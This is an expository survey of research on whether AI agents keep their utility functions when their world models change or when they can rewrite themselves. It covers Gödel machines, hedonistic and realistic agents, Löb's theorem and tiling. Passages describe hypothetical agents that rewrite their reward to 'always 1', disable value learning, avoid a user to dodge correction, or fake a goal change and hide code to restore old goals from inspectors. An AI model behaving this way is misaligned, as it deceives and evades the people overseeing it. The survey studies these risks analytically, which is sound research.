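De Blanc's solution is to translate each state s of the new model into the old one with a map φ, then give s the utility U(φ(s)), where U is the old utility function. When a new state has no exact counterpart, φ divides it between several old states, and the agent averages their utilities.

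To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that lets each model reproduce the other's predictions. If we translate a state of the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back, we should get something close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the agent will see. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and chooses the translations with the smallest total divergence.

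In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best translation de Blanc's program found. The third column gives the new utilities for the agent's original goal of standing at the right end, and the last column gives them for an agent that valued the four old squares at 0, 4, 10 and 0.

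| New square | Old counterpart | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if the old squares were worth 0, 4, 10 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The first agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. The second agent's results are harder to justify, because nothing in its original preferences implied that the middle square was worth 7. That number comes from a rough compromise in the translation. In the new model, an agent that moves right from the middle square is certain to reach square 4, but the route through the old model gives this only a 36% chance and gives square 5 a 50% chance.

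De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it also involves choices that neither model determines. It gives equal weight to errors about movement and errors about what the agent sees, and a different weighting could produce a different translation. The program found several translations that no small change would improve, and de Blanc reports the best from ten runs.

A deeper difficulty is that the method matches states only by their behavior, without regard to what they mean to the designers. If two old states could be swapped without changing any of the old model's predictions, the method gives no basis for choosing between the two ways of matching them to the new model, even if one state had a utility of 1 and the other 0. De Blanc intended the paper as a starting point for work on the problem. The method works only for models with a finite number of states, and takes too much computation for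 large ones.

### Concepts that survive a change of model

Some concepts should be easier to translate than others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when an agent can be sure that a variable in its own model will have a counterpart in someone else's. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. The first agent's variable is certain to be translatable if and only if it meets two conditions:

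- **Mediation:** Once we know the variable, one part of the observations tells us nothing more about another part.
- **Redundancy:** We can work out the variable from any one part alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions, at least approximately. Once we know the temperature, the details of one region don't help us predict those of a distant one, and we can find the temperature by examining any large region. Any other model that explains what the regions have in common must therefore contain enough information to work out the temperature. The energy of a single molecule fails the second condition, because we can't learn it by examining other parts of the gas.

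De Blanc's temperature-controlling agent might therefore recover its goal in a model based on quantum physics. But variables like this don't always exist, and nobody has shown that concepts such as consent or a good life meet the two conditions. The two models must also agree about the relevant observations, although they can disagree about others.

*Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) extends Savage's axioms on preferences to agents that discover new outcomes or start to distinguish outcomes they had lumped together. Under these axioms, such a change can only rescale the utilities of the outcomes that remain, so the relative sizes of the differences between those utilities stay the same.

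This rule is less arbitrary than de Blanc's translation, but it covers fewer cases. If "the patient survives" splits into "survives and recovers" and "survives in a coma", neither new outcome is the same as the old one, so the rule doesn't determine the utility of either.

### Preferences without complete worlds

De Blanc's agent has to translate its utility function because the function scores the states of a particular model. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, questions whether a rational agent needs such a function. He rejects what he calls reductive utility, in which the agent assigns each complete physical description of the universe a number that a program can calculate. If such an agent values beauty, its utility function has to include a method for detecting beauty in an arrangement of particles.

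The requirement that a program can calculate the utility also rules out some simple preferences. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program that reads through the history of the world can return 10 when it finds a press, but if there is no press, it will search forever and never return −10.

Demski's alternative starts from the framework of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. The agent assigns probabilities and desirabilities to propositions, such as "the patient goes home today", and never needs a complete description of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Jeffrey's equation for the desirability of a proposition p that could be true in several ways, p₁, p₂ and so on:

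Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p).

Suppose a patient who goes home today has an 80% chance of recovering, with a desirability of 10, and a 20% chance of relapsing, with a desirability of −5. Going home has a desirability of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7. The agent could divide "recovers" into recovering with a nurse's help, worth 12, and recovering without it, worth 8. If these are equally likely, "recovers" still has a desirability of 10. Bolker's theorem assumes that the agent can always divide propositions further, so it never reaches a complete world.

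The main axiom, Averaging, is that if p and q can't both be true, "p or q" can't be better than both or worse than both. Another, Impartiality, provides a test of whether two equally desirable propositions are equally likely. Jeffrey admitted that this axiom "is there because we need it". The framework doesn't directly rule out the choices that Allais's subjects made. But its standard version still requires complete, transitive and continuous preferences, so giving up utilities over worlds doesn't allow preferential gaps.

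The framework is also attractive for AI that is part of the world it acts on. As *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* explains, Savage's theory separates an agent's acts from the states to which it gives probabilities, whereas Jeffrey and Bolker treat both as propositions. An agent could therefore have beliefs about its own sensors, and give "the patient is well" a higher desirability than "my sensors report that the patient is well". This would help against self-delusion only if the agent's desirabilities actually had that pattern.

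The framework also handles the button problem. Suppose pressing the button is worth 10 and never pressing it is worth −10. The agent gives a 10% probability to never pressing it, 45% to pressing it on the first day, 22.5% to the second, and half as much each day after that. Its situation then has a desirability of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. If the first day passes without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button falls to 82% and the desirability to 6.4. After three days without a press, the desirability is only 0.6. Pressing the button now is worth 10, so the agent presses it at once, without having to search through an infinite history.

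### What Demski's proposal leaves open

In the comments on *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Vanessa Kosoy agrees that changes of ontology are a problem but thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker framework is only a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and explain how their desirabilities change as the agent learns. If an agent values "the patient recovers" and then learns that its concept of recovery was confused, Jeffrey's equation doesn't determine what it should value instead.

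Kosoy also doubts that an agent has to give up its utility function. The function could refer to people and other large-scale things from the start, and the agent could learn physics as a more detailed account of how those things behave. Demski accepts that this is one way to avoid defining utility in terms of particles.

The solution to the button problem depends on the agent's beliefs being simple. Kosoy imagines a machine that runs a randomly chosen program and presses the button on the day the program finishes. We can calculate the chance of a press on any particular day. But no program can calculate the chance that the machine will ever press the button as accurately as we like, because this is the chance that a random program ever finishes. So the agent can't calculate how desirable its situation is either.

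Demski would prefer to replace the axioms with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unsettled claims, including mathematical ones. The agent could revise its expectations in any way that didn't make them too easy to exploit. He concedes that if waiting brought some benefit, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while always expecting to press it later.

Demski and Kosoy also disagree about how people's values fit together. Demski imagines trying to reconcile an economist's outlook, in which only individuals' happiness counts, with a hippie's, in which people and things can have good or bad energy. He thinks reconciling them takes philosophical work that might never end, so there may be no final list of things for a utility function to score. Kosoy sees no reason to expect principles of rationality to settle such questions. Kosoy thinks people's preferences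 change over time, and that an AI should learn how they change as it would learn any other fact about people.

### What can stay fixed

Imagine that in 1940 designers had built a medical AI to prevent deaths, with a utility function that counted patients as alive while their hearts were beating. Ventilators later let doctors keep a heart beating in someone whose brain had permanently stopped working. The AI's utility function could be fixed in three different senses, and how the AI treats such a patient could depend on which one applies.

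If only the code is fixed, the AI keeps counting the patient as alive. Designers can check that the code hasn't changed by comparing two copies of the program, but this doesn't ensure that the AI is still doing what they wanted.

The designers might instead want the function to keep referring to death itself, whatever science discovers about it. This works best for concepts like temperature, which any good model will contain. But the designers' idea of death in 1940 may not have determined whether a case they had never considered counted as death.

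The third possibility is a fixed rule for determining what the utility function's terms refer to as the AI's understanding changes. For example, the AI might count a patient as dead if most doctors would do so after learning the relevant facts. Value learners and coherent extrapolated volition both use rules of roughly this kind. The AI could then change its mind about whether a patient is dead without replacing its utility function.

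A fixed rule seems the most realistic of the three for a system that keeps learning, but it leaves much of the designers' original problem unsolved. Two AIs that start with the same utilities could come to want different things if their rules differ. Goal preservation wouldn't prevent this, because it gives an agent a reason to stop people from editing its utility function, and an agent can learn a better model without any such edit.

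The rule's terms must also keep their meaning. "Most doctors" might come to include machines, or people whose opinions the AI had shaped. The designers could avoid this by stating the rule entirely in terms of the AI's inputs, which mean the same thing under every model the AI might use. But the AI would then have a reason to fake those inputs.

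## Whether a perfectly rational agent would keep its utility function when it can rewrite it

Omohundro argued informally that advanced AI would protect its utility function, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. He did not specify how an agent must reason for this to happen. Other researchers have proved versions of the claim for idealised agents that can rewrite their own programs. These proofs assume that the agent values its own future in a particular way, and an agent could be highly intelligent without doing so.

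### Two early results

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a machine that can rewrite any part of its own code. The machine runs two programs side by side. One deals with the outside world, for example by controlling a robot. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, environment, initial code and utility function. The machine makes a rewrite only once it has proved that doing so now has a higher expected utility than leaving the code alone.

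If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching for something better, so it won't accept a small improvement if it would do better to wait for a larger one. It can compare editing with waiting without calculating the exact utility of either. For instance, if a quick edit would double the speed of the proof search, it may be easy to prove that the edit is worth the time.

The machine could in principle rewrite its utility function, since that is part of its code. People often asked Schmidhuber whether it might switch to a bogus function that gave enormous rewards. He answered that it could not, because it would first have to prove that the switch was useful according to its present function. But it may still make other drastic changes that are useful according to its present function. For example, if it can get the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible, it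 may delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs.

This guarantee holds only if the axioms are consistent, and the machine has to reject even useful rewrites if it can't prove that they are improvements. Schmidhuber also designed the machine to judge every rewrite by its present utility function. His result therefore shows that a self-rewriting machine can protect its goals, but not that machines built differently would do so.

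Hibbard proved a related result in 2012 for an agent that doesn't have to find proofs. Each time it acts, the agent also picks the policy it will use afterwards. Hibbard's Proposition 4 is that the agent will always pick its present policy again if it discounts the future at a constant rate, the environment can't read or alter its program, and it changes its policy only for a strict improvement. No replacement can be a strict improvement, because the present policy already makes the best available choice after every history.

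The agent can still improve its beliefs. Hibbard explains that an agent has to evaluate a new way of predicting events by comparing the new predictions with its past observations, rather than by using its old way to predict what will happen. It already makes this comparison whenever it learns.

The third assumption has a weakness. An agent indifferent between keeping its program and wrecking it would also satisfy Proposition 4, because it would never see wrecking the program as a strict improvement.

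### Three ways of valuing the future

Everitt and colleagues dropped that assumption and compared three kinds of agent. In their model, every action also picks the agent's next utility function. Suppose an agent is choosing its first action. Its present utility function is u₁, its utility function after this action will be u₂, the next will be u₃, and so on. The history up to and including the first step is h₁, the history through the second is h₂, and γ is the discount factor. The agent averages the following sums over everything that might happen.

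| Agent | Sum that it averages | Policy that it assumes will choose its later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + … | Its present policy |
| Ignorant | u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + … | Its present policy |
| Realistic | u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + … | Whatever policy it will have by then |

A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function but overlooks how a rewrite would affect its later choices. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, and it correctly predicts how a rewritten version of itself would act.

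Everitt and colleagues imagine a capable agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and its utility function returns that reward. Its designers want it to find good moves, but it discovers a bug that lets it change its utility function to "always 1" by typing a command.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent earns 0.8 a step by playing well. If it keeps its utility function, its discounted total is 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 0.8 + … = 8. If it makes the rewrite along with its next move, it still earns 0.8 for that move. But afterwards every move has the same utility for it, so it plays carelessly and earns only 0.1 a step.

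| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.1 + … = 1.7 | Keeps |

The hedonistic agent scores its future with the new utility function, which gives every step a 1. The ignorant agent assumes that it will keep playing well however it changes its utility function. Only the realistic agent recognises that it would lose most of its reward if it made the change.

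### What the theorems establish

Everitt and colleagues prove a general theorem for each kind of agent. Theorem 14 shows that adopting "always 1" at every step is optimal for a hedonistic agent, because no sequence of scores between 0 and 1 can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and this choice achieves that maximum. The agent may then care only about staying in operation to keep receiving perfect scores, which could make it hard to control. Alternatively, it might not care whether anyone shuts it down.

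An ignorant agent expects the same value whichever rewrite it chooses (Theorem 15). It may therefore rewrite itself or not, and could seriously damage itself by accident. A Mars rover that damages its own computer by driving into a rock has also modified itself in this sense.

By Theorem 16, if a realistic agent starts with the best policy according to u₁, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions according to u₁. The agent gives every possible percept a probability above zero, so a successor that would make a bad move after any one of them has a lower expected value than an otherwise identical successor without that flaw. The agent therefore picks a successor that will also choose well, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

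Hibbard showed that there is a best policy that never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues improved on this by showing that every best policy makes only harmless modifications, so the result holds however the agent breaks ties between equally good policies.

The theorem guarantees only that the agent's choices stay the same, so the agent could still rewrite its utility function in ways that do not affect them. For example, the chess agent could halve the utility of every outcome. It could also adopt a program that would play terribly after an illegal move, as long as the program never made one. This might matter outside the model, for instance if an interface fault entered an illegal move for the agent.

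Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well by their original standards, since this is what they maximise. The results for the other two agents are more informative, because those agents may abandon their designers' goal even though they too can look far ahead and calculate perfectly.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström would say that the hedonistic agent keeps its real goal. In their 2020 paper, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, they consider an AI that seems to have some goal, keeps a running score of its progress, and then tampers with the score. They argue that people were wrong about the AI's goal, which was always a high score. But if we always redescribe a change of goal in this way, the claim that agents preserve their goals no longer predicts what they will do, and the designers of the chess agent would still have a machine that no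 longer tried to win.

### What the realistic agent needs

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent optimises perfectly. An agent that only approximates the best choice could approve a slightly harmful rewrite.

The agent must also know what each rewrite would do. In the model, it chooses its next utility function directly, but a real machine would edit code and might not foresee every consequence. Everitt and colleagues thought the next step was to study agents that have to learn the effects of modifying themselves.

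A further assumption is that utilities and beliefs don't depend on the rewrites themselves. For utilities, this means that the agent neither likes nor dislikes rewriting itself. Designers therefore don't have to penalise self-modification, which is convenient because some modifications are useful, such as one that produces the same behaviour with less computation. For beliefs, it means that the world responds only to the agent's actions, not to its internal changes. If two versions of the chess agent make the same moves, their opponents treat them the same, even if one has the goal of winning and the other has no goal.

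The model allows the agent to modify itself in any way at any time. This makes the result stronger, because an agent with fewer opportunities to modify itself has fewer ways to go wrong. But the model doesn't cover changes that other people make to the agent. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with its inputs, for example by making the chess program report wins that never happened.

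### When others can see the utility function

The assumption about beliefs fails if other agents can inspect an AI's goals and respond to them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, give three conditions that they expect to hold in most cases where an AI would want to change its own function:

1. The AI expects the change to leave it better off as measured by its old utility function.
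2. The AI cares about how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

Miller and colleagues argue that the first condition can be satisfied, even though it seems that an AI could adopt any behaviour that is better by its old standards without changing its utility function. They reply that changing the function may itself be part of the best behaviour. Suppose a villain holds a gun to your head and will shoot you and destroy everything you care about unless your values change. If the villain has a scanner that reveals what you value, pretending to change won't help.

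Suppose the owner of the chess server can read the chess agent's utility function, and will switch the agent off after its next move unless it adopts "always 1". Keeping its function is now worth only the 0.8 it earns for that move, while the rewrite is still worth 1.7. The realistic agent therefore makes the rewrite it previously refused, because it still chooses whichever option is worth more by its current utility function.

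An agent can therefore be willing to change its goals for enough compensation. The forum post *Proper value learning through indifference* calculates what Gandhi should demand for becoming a mass murderer. The amount is the difference, by his present values, between the good he would do as himself and the harm he would do as a murderer. In practice it would be enormous, so Gandhi would almost always refuse. Without the owner's threat, the chess agent would need 8 − 1.7 = 6.3 in compensation. It would accept the rewrite if opponents who saw its new goal then let it win often enough to gain more than that.

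Most of the cases in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* involve promises and threats. Suppose Alice can be nice or mean to an AI, and the AI promises to reward her if she is nice. Once she has been nice, the AI gains nothing by rewarding her. Alice foresees this and is mean. Both could do better if the AI visibly changed its utility function so that it would hate to break its word. A good reputation might serve the same purpose, but less well for an AI that can rewrite itself. Such an AI would have less to lose by cheating someone, because it could modify itself afterward to win back people's trust.

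The paper also includes a story about a paperclip maximiser that has reached roughly human intelligence. Its programmers worry that it will eventually turn them into paperclips, and consider switching it off. The AI could promise to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep this promise once it was powerful, and they would probably realise this. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. Later it adds the flourishing of humanity, because people other than the programmers might also want to switch it off, and gives each of the three goals a third of the weight.

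The AI then worries that a group could blackmail it into changing its utility function again, in a way it would now regard as terrible, by credibly threatening to kill many people or destroy many paperclips. It therefore gives itself an enormous dislike of giving in to blackmail and makes sure that potential blackmailers know this, so that they have little reason to threaten it. After these changes, the AI no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it becomes powerful enough to do so.

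This change would be hard to design because, as Miller and colleagues point out, blackmail is difficult to distinguish from ordinary bargaining. If two people have $100 to divide, one who refuses to accept less than $80 seems close to a blackmailer, but a barista who won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays is not one. An AI that dreaded giving in to every such demand could hardly buy anything.

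An AI would not always want to make itself honest. Suppose it has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the AI knows which. Attackers leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if they can't tell which it is, they only raid the fields. An AI that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever this is true, so its silence reveals a weak one. If being left alone is worth 10, a raid 8 and destruction 0, an honest AI can expect (10 + 0)/2 = 5. An AI known to be able to lie can expect 8, because attackers don't believe its announcements and so only raid the fields.

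The exception also depends on whether others can verify the change. By its old standards, an AI would usually do better to fake the change convincingly than to make it. It could also make the change but hide a program that later restored its old utility function. Other agents would look for evidence that was hard to fake. The changed AI might search its own code for such a program, since it would no longer want its old function back. If verification is poor, we should expect more deception and fewer real changes of goal.

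A series of voluntary changes to an AI's utility function can end badly by the standards of its original function. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and both adopt a function that gives equal weight to the two products. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree, because peace would produce enough extra thumbtacks to outweigh the loss of every paperclip. Each change was an improvement by the function they had at the time, but the former paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips. It could have prevented this by making itself refuse any later change that was worse by its original function, though its ally might then have trusted it less.

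How much an AI would change its utility function depends on the other agents around it. Miller and colleagues expect an AI that is by far the most powerful agent to keep its function, because it need not worry about how others treat it. They think one that faces a few powerful rivals would probably make some changes. Among many equally matched AIs that were barely surviving, they think competition could force each to replace almost all of its original goal with one that helped it influence the others. This last prediction is the most speculative, because the AIs might agree to limit the competition. But the second situation requires only that an AI depend on others who can tell something about what it wants. An AI would be in that position if its developers could inspect its goals and switch it off.

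### Learners that stop learning

Realistic agents can also undermine a design that relies on their goals changing. Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers build a value learner whose utility function is replaced as it learns, a realistic agent will have an incentive to modify itself so that it stops learning.

The drone in the earlier example isn't sure where to deliver its owner's sandwich. Suppose its designers give it the goal "deliver to the owner's home", because home is more likely to be right, and program it to replace this goal if later evidence favours work. The drone thinks there is a 40% chance of this. Its present utility function assigns 1 to a home delivery and 0 to a workplace delivery. If it keeps learning, its expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Disabling its learning and flying to the home guarantees a utility of 1, so it does that.

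Dewey's kind of value learner doesn't have this problem, because its fixed goal is to deliver the sandwich wherever the owner wants it. Flying to the home without checking is worth 0.6 to this drone, while finding out first is worth 1, so it keeps learning. According to Armstrong, the underlying difficulty is that learning values differs from learning facts. The agent already has values when it learns new ones, and these can affect how willing it is to learn.

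*Proper value learning through indifference* takes another approach and makes the agent indifferent to whether its values change. If the first drone received a bonus of 1 whenever its goal changed to "work", continuing to learn would be worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1, the same as stopping. The post warns against instead giving an AI a strong desire to improve its values, because nobody knows how it would try to do so.

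Exploration raises a similar problem. Designers often make a learning agent try random actions now and then so that it doesn't get stuck with a mistaken view of the world. Random actions usually lower expected utility according to the agent's current beliefs, so a realistic agent may remove this feature. If those beliefs are wrong, the agent might never find out.

An agent could also lose its ability to learn as a side effect of improving its performance. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) studies when seemingly rational changes preserve or destroy the conditions for learning. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that an agent that expands its capacity without limit may no longer be able to generalise from a limited number of corrections. For example, fifty corrections might identify the right rule among a hundred candidates,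 but leave thousands of candidates if there were a billion to start with. The agent could then follow all fifty corrections and still misbehave in a new situation. Its designers would have lost much of their influence over it, even if its utility function had not changed.

### Which agents the proof covers

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, ask which reinforcement learners meet the conditions for goal preservation. An agent must use a model of the world to predict futures and evaluate them by its present utility function. Model-free agents don't do this, because they learn directly from experience which actions lead to reward. An agent must also predict how modifying itself would affect its later choices. Q-learning, a standard training method, doesn't meet this condition because it values each action as if the agent will always act optimally afterwards. Finally,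 the utility function must not itself favour modification, but a learned one might.

Designers may even want an agent to fail the second condition. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares agents that consider how a change to their reward function would affect their later behaviour with agents that ignore this effect. In one example, an agent that considers it avoids both its user and the part of its program that defines its rewards, so that it can keep collecting rocks. An agent that ignored the effect would have less reason to resist correction, but it could damage its own goals by accident.

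Greater intelligence would not necessarily turn an ignorant or hedonistic agent into a realistic one. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could have an accurate model of self-modification and still choose its actions by the ignorant agent's formula. A hedonistic agent that became better at planning might only become better at finding ways to rewrite its goal. They proved that realistic agents preserve their goals, but not that intelligence as such leads an agent to do so.

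## Whether a limited agent can keep its utility function through many rewrites

The proof that a realistic agent keeps its goals assumes that the agent always finds the best action. A real machine will sometimes choose a successor slightly worse than the best one available. One such choice may not matter, but the successor will make its own mistakes when it chooses the next version, and a self-improving AI might go through thousands of versions.

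### Four kinds of imperfection

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, worked out how much utility an agent could lose through such mistakes. They kept the model in which each action also selects the agent's policy for the next step, and gave the agent one of four flaws. The loss at step t is the most discounted utility the agent could get from then on, minus what it will actually get, with utility at step t itself undiscounted. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, so an agent with a discount factor of γ can lose at most 1/(1−γ). The examples in the table use ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, so the maximum loss is 20.

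| Flaw | What it means | Largest possible loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect optimisation | The agent's choice can be worth up to ε less than the best one | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)) | 0.01 at step 1, about 1.6 at step 100, 20 by step 150 |
| Wrong utilities | The utility of each step can be off by up to ε | 2ε/(1−γ) | 0.4 at any step |
| Wrong beliefs | The probability of any set of next percepts can be off by up to ε | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | 6.4 at any step |
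| Impatience | The agent's discount factor γ is lower than the correct one, γ* | About (2γ*^k − 1)/(1−γ*), where γ^k = 1/2 | 75 out of a possible 100, if γ* is 0.99 |

Imperfect optimisation is the only flaw that gets worse over time. An agent with this flaw may accept a successor whose future is worth 0.01 less than the best available, measured in today's utility. Utility one step away counts for 95% as much as utility now, so when the successor takes over, it can be 0.01/0.95, or about 0.0105, below the best. The successor may choose the next version just as carelessly, and the possible loss grows by about 5% a step until all the available utility could be lost. An agent with the same flaw that couldn't rewrite itself would never be more than 0.01 below the best.

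Errors in the utility function don't accumulate like this. A perfect optimiser with a slightly wrong utility function chooses the successor that scores highest on that function, so the successor repeats the old mistakes and adds no new ones. If the utilities are off by at most 0.01 a step, then at worst the agent overrates one plan by 0.01 a step and underrates a better plan by the same amount. The resulting loss of 0.02 a step adds up to 0.4 over the whole discounted future, however many times the agent rewrites itself.

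A loss that stays constant can still be large. Suppose an agent must choose between 14 perfect steps followed by worthless ones forever, and 14 worthless steps followed by perfect ones forever. With a discount factor of 0.95, it values the first plan at 10.2 and the second at 9.8, so it takes the first. With the correct factor of 0.99, the first plan is worth only 13.1 and the second 86.9.

### How much the worst case matters

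These figures are worst cases, which an agent would reach only if its mistakes were the most harmful ones its flaw allowed. Tětek and colleagues describe a simple environment in which an agent with random errors in its utilities could still lose 0.1 on average, compared with 0.4 in the worst case.

However, the bound for imperfect optimisers is an average over everything that might happen, so an unlucky agent could lose more. Suppose there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that the agent will see a red light after its first action. It adopts a successor that acts perfectly unless the light is red, in which case the successor gets no utility from then on. The agent would lose 19 if the light were red, but the average loss is only 0.0095, so an agent with ε = 0.01 might accept this successor.

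Whether the growing loss matters also depends on why the agent discounts the future. Judged from the first step, the agent never loses more than 0.01, because it gives step 150 a weight of only about 1 in 2,000. Designers who cared equally little about the distant future would have no reason to worry. But if designers add discounting only because planning further ahead takes too much computation, as they may, they would still care about step 150 and the agent would hardly care. Heavier discounting makes this worse because the bound reaches its maximum sooner, at step 67 with γ = 0.9 compared with step 918 with γ = 0.99.

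An agent that knew it made mistakes might be more reluctant to rewrite itself. Tětek and colleagues leave this open, because the agent's reasoning about its own mistakes could also be wrong. They also assume the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time, and that nobody corrects it.

### Löb's theorem

An agent might try to rule out bad successors by proving that each one is safe before creating it. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents like this in 2013 and ran into an obstacle that comes from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb.

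Let T be a proof system strong enough to do arithmetic. T can express claims about its own proofs, including "if T proves X, then X", which means that any proof of X in T can be trusted. Löb's theorem, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives in symbols, is that T can prove this claim only if it can prove X.

The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then X". Logicians have a standard method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves in this way.

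1. Suppose T proves S. Then T proves "if T proves S, then X". T can also check its proof of S, so it proves "T proves S". Combining these, it proves X.
2. T can go through step 1 itself, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves X".
3. We assumed that T proves "if T proves X, then X". Together with step 2, this gives "if T proves S, then X", which is equivalent to S. So T proves S.
4. By step 1, T proves X.

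Suppose an agent acts only after proving in T that its action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. The agent knows that the successor will open a valve only if T proves that opening the valve is safe. To conclude that opening it is safe, the agent needs to prove "if T proves that opening the valve is safe, then opening it is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can prove this in T only if T already proves that opening the valve is safe. The agent could check every action of the successor in advance, but then it would gain little by building a successor that was better at finding proofs.

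The agent can't solve the problem by adding to T a general assumption that whatever T proves is true and letting the successor use the enlarged system, T′, because the agent would then need to trust T′. If a system could prove that whatever it proves is true, it would prove "if this system proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) applies the same reasoning to a machine that edits its own code. The paper points out that the machine needs to establish that everything it proves after the edit will be true, but it can't establish this even about what it proves now.

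The obstacle also arises outside formal proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy the conditions from which Löb's theorem follows. Many of these logics include the rule that whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent can also form sentences about its own knowledge, Löb's theorem implies that it knows everything, including contradictions.

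### What the remedies give up

One remedy is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on up to T₁₀. An agent that uses T₁₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉. But each successor can prove less than the one before. After ten rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor in this way.

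Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed two endless sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of proving power. But people usually imagine a self-improving AI whose successors can prove more than it can, and a guaranteed minimum doesn't provide that.

The designers could instead stop the machine from rewriting certain parts of its code, such as the part that checks proofs. A fixed checker would not need to verify a replacement for itself, although it would still have to check each change to the rest of the machine. The AI could then no longer improve every part of itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* proposes two logics that avoid the contradiction by weakening the usual assumptions about knowledge and belief.

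Others have turned from proof to probability. Demski says in the forum post *seeking collaborators* that he has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem, because maximising expected value seems to describe an agent better than proving every action safe does. He works on tiling, which means finding properties that agents will preserve when they modify themselves or build successors.

Early work on tiling for such agents used reflective oracles, imaginary devices that reveal the output of any computation, including one that consults the oracle. An agent with an oracle can trust its successor because it can foresee everything the successor will do. A real agent would have to trust a successor it couldn't predict in detail. There is also a limited result for agents based on logical induction, which need no oracle. Demski thinks researchers are still far from being able to draw concrete,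 non-obvious advice about real systems from tiling results.

A theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport shows that an agent will not strictly prefer to modify itself if it has coherent probabilities and knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken the second condition. An error in the agent's trust in its own later choices leads to an error of the same size in the result. But to rule out harmful modifications in the long run, the error has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, whichever modification it is considering.

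Hibbard doubts that proof would have given an AI much security in the first place. A proof about the physical world must assume how likely various observations are and how reliable the machine's memory is. If those assumptions are wrong, the conclusion may be wrong however carefully the machine reasons. This is a good objection to proofs that an action will turn out well, but it has less force against proofs about software, such as a proof that a faster sorting routine always produces the same list as the old one.

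### No algorithm for every rewrite

Even without self-trust, a machine might hope to have a general method for checking rewrites. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether a certain kind of rewrite leaves a given property unchanged. The theorem has three conditions:

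1. The property depends only on what a program computes, and a program that never gives any answer lacks it.
2. An algorithm carries out the rewrite, and two programs that compute the same thing still do so after the rewrite.
3. A program that never gives any answer still lacks the property after the rewrite, and at least one program that has the property loses it.

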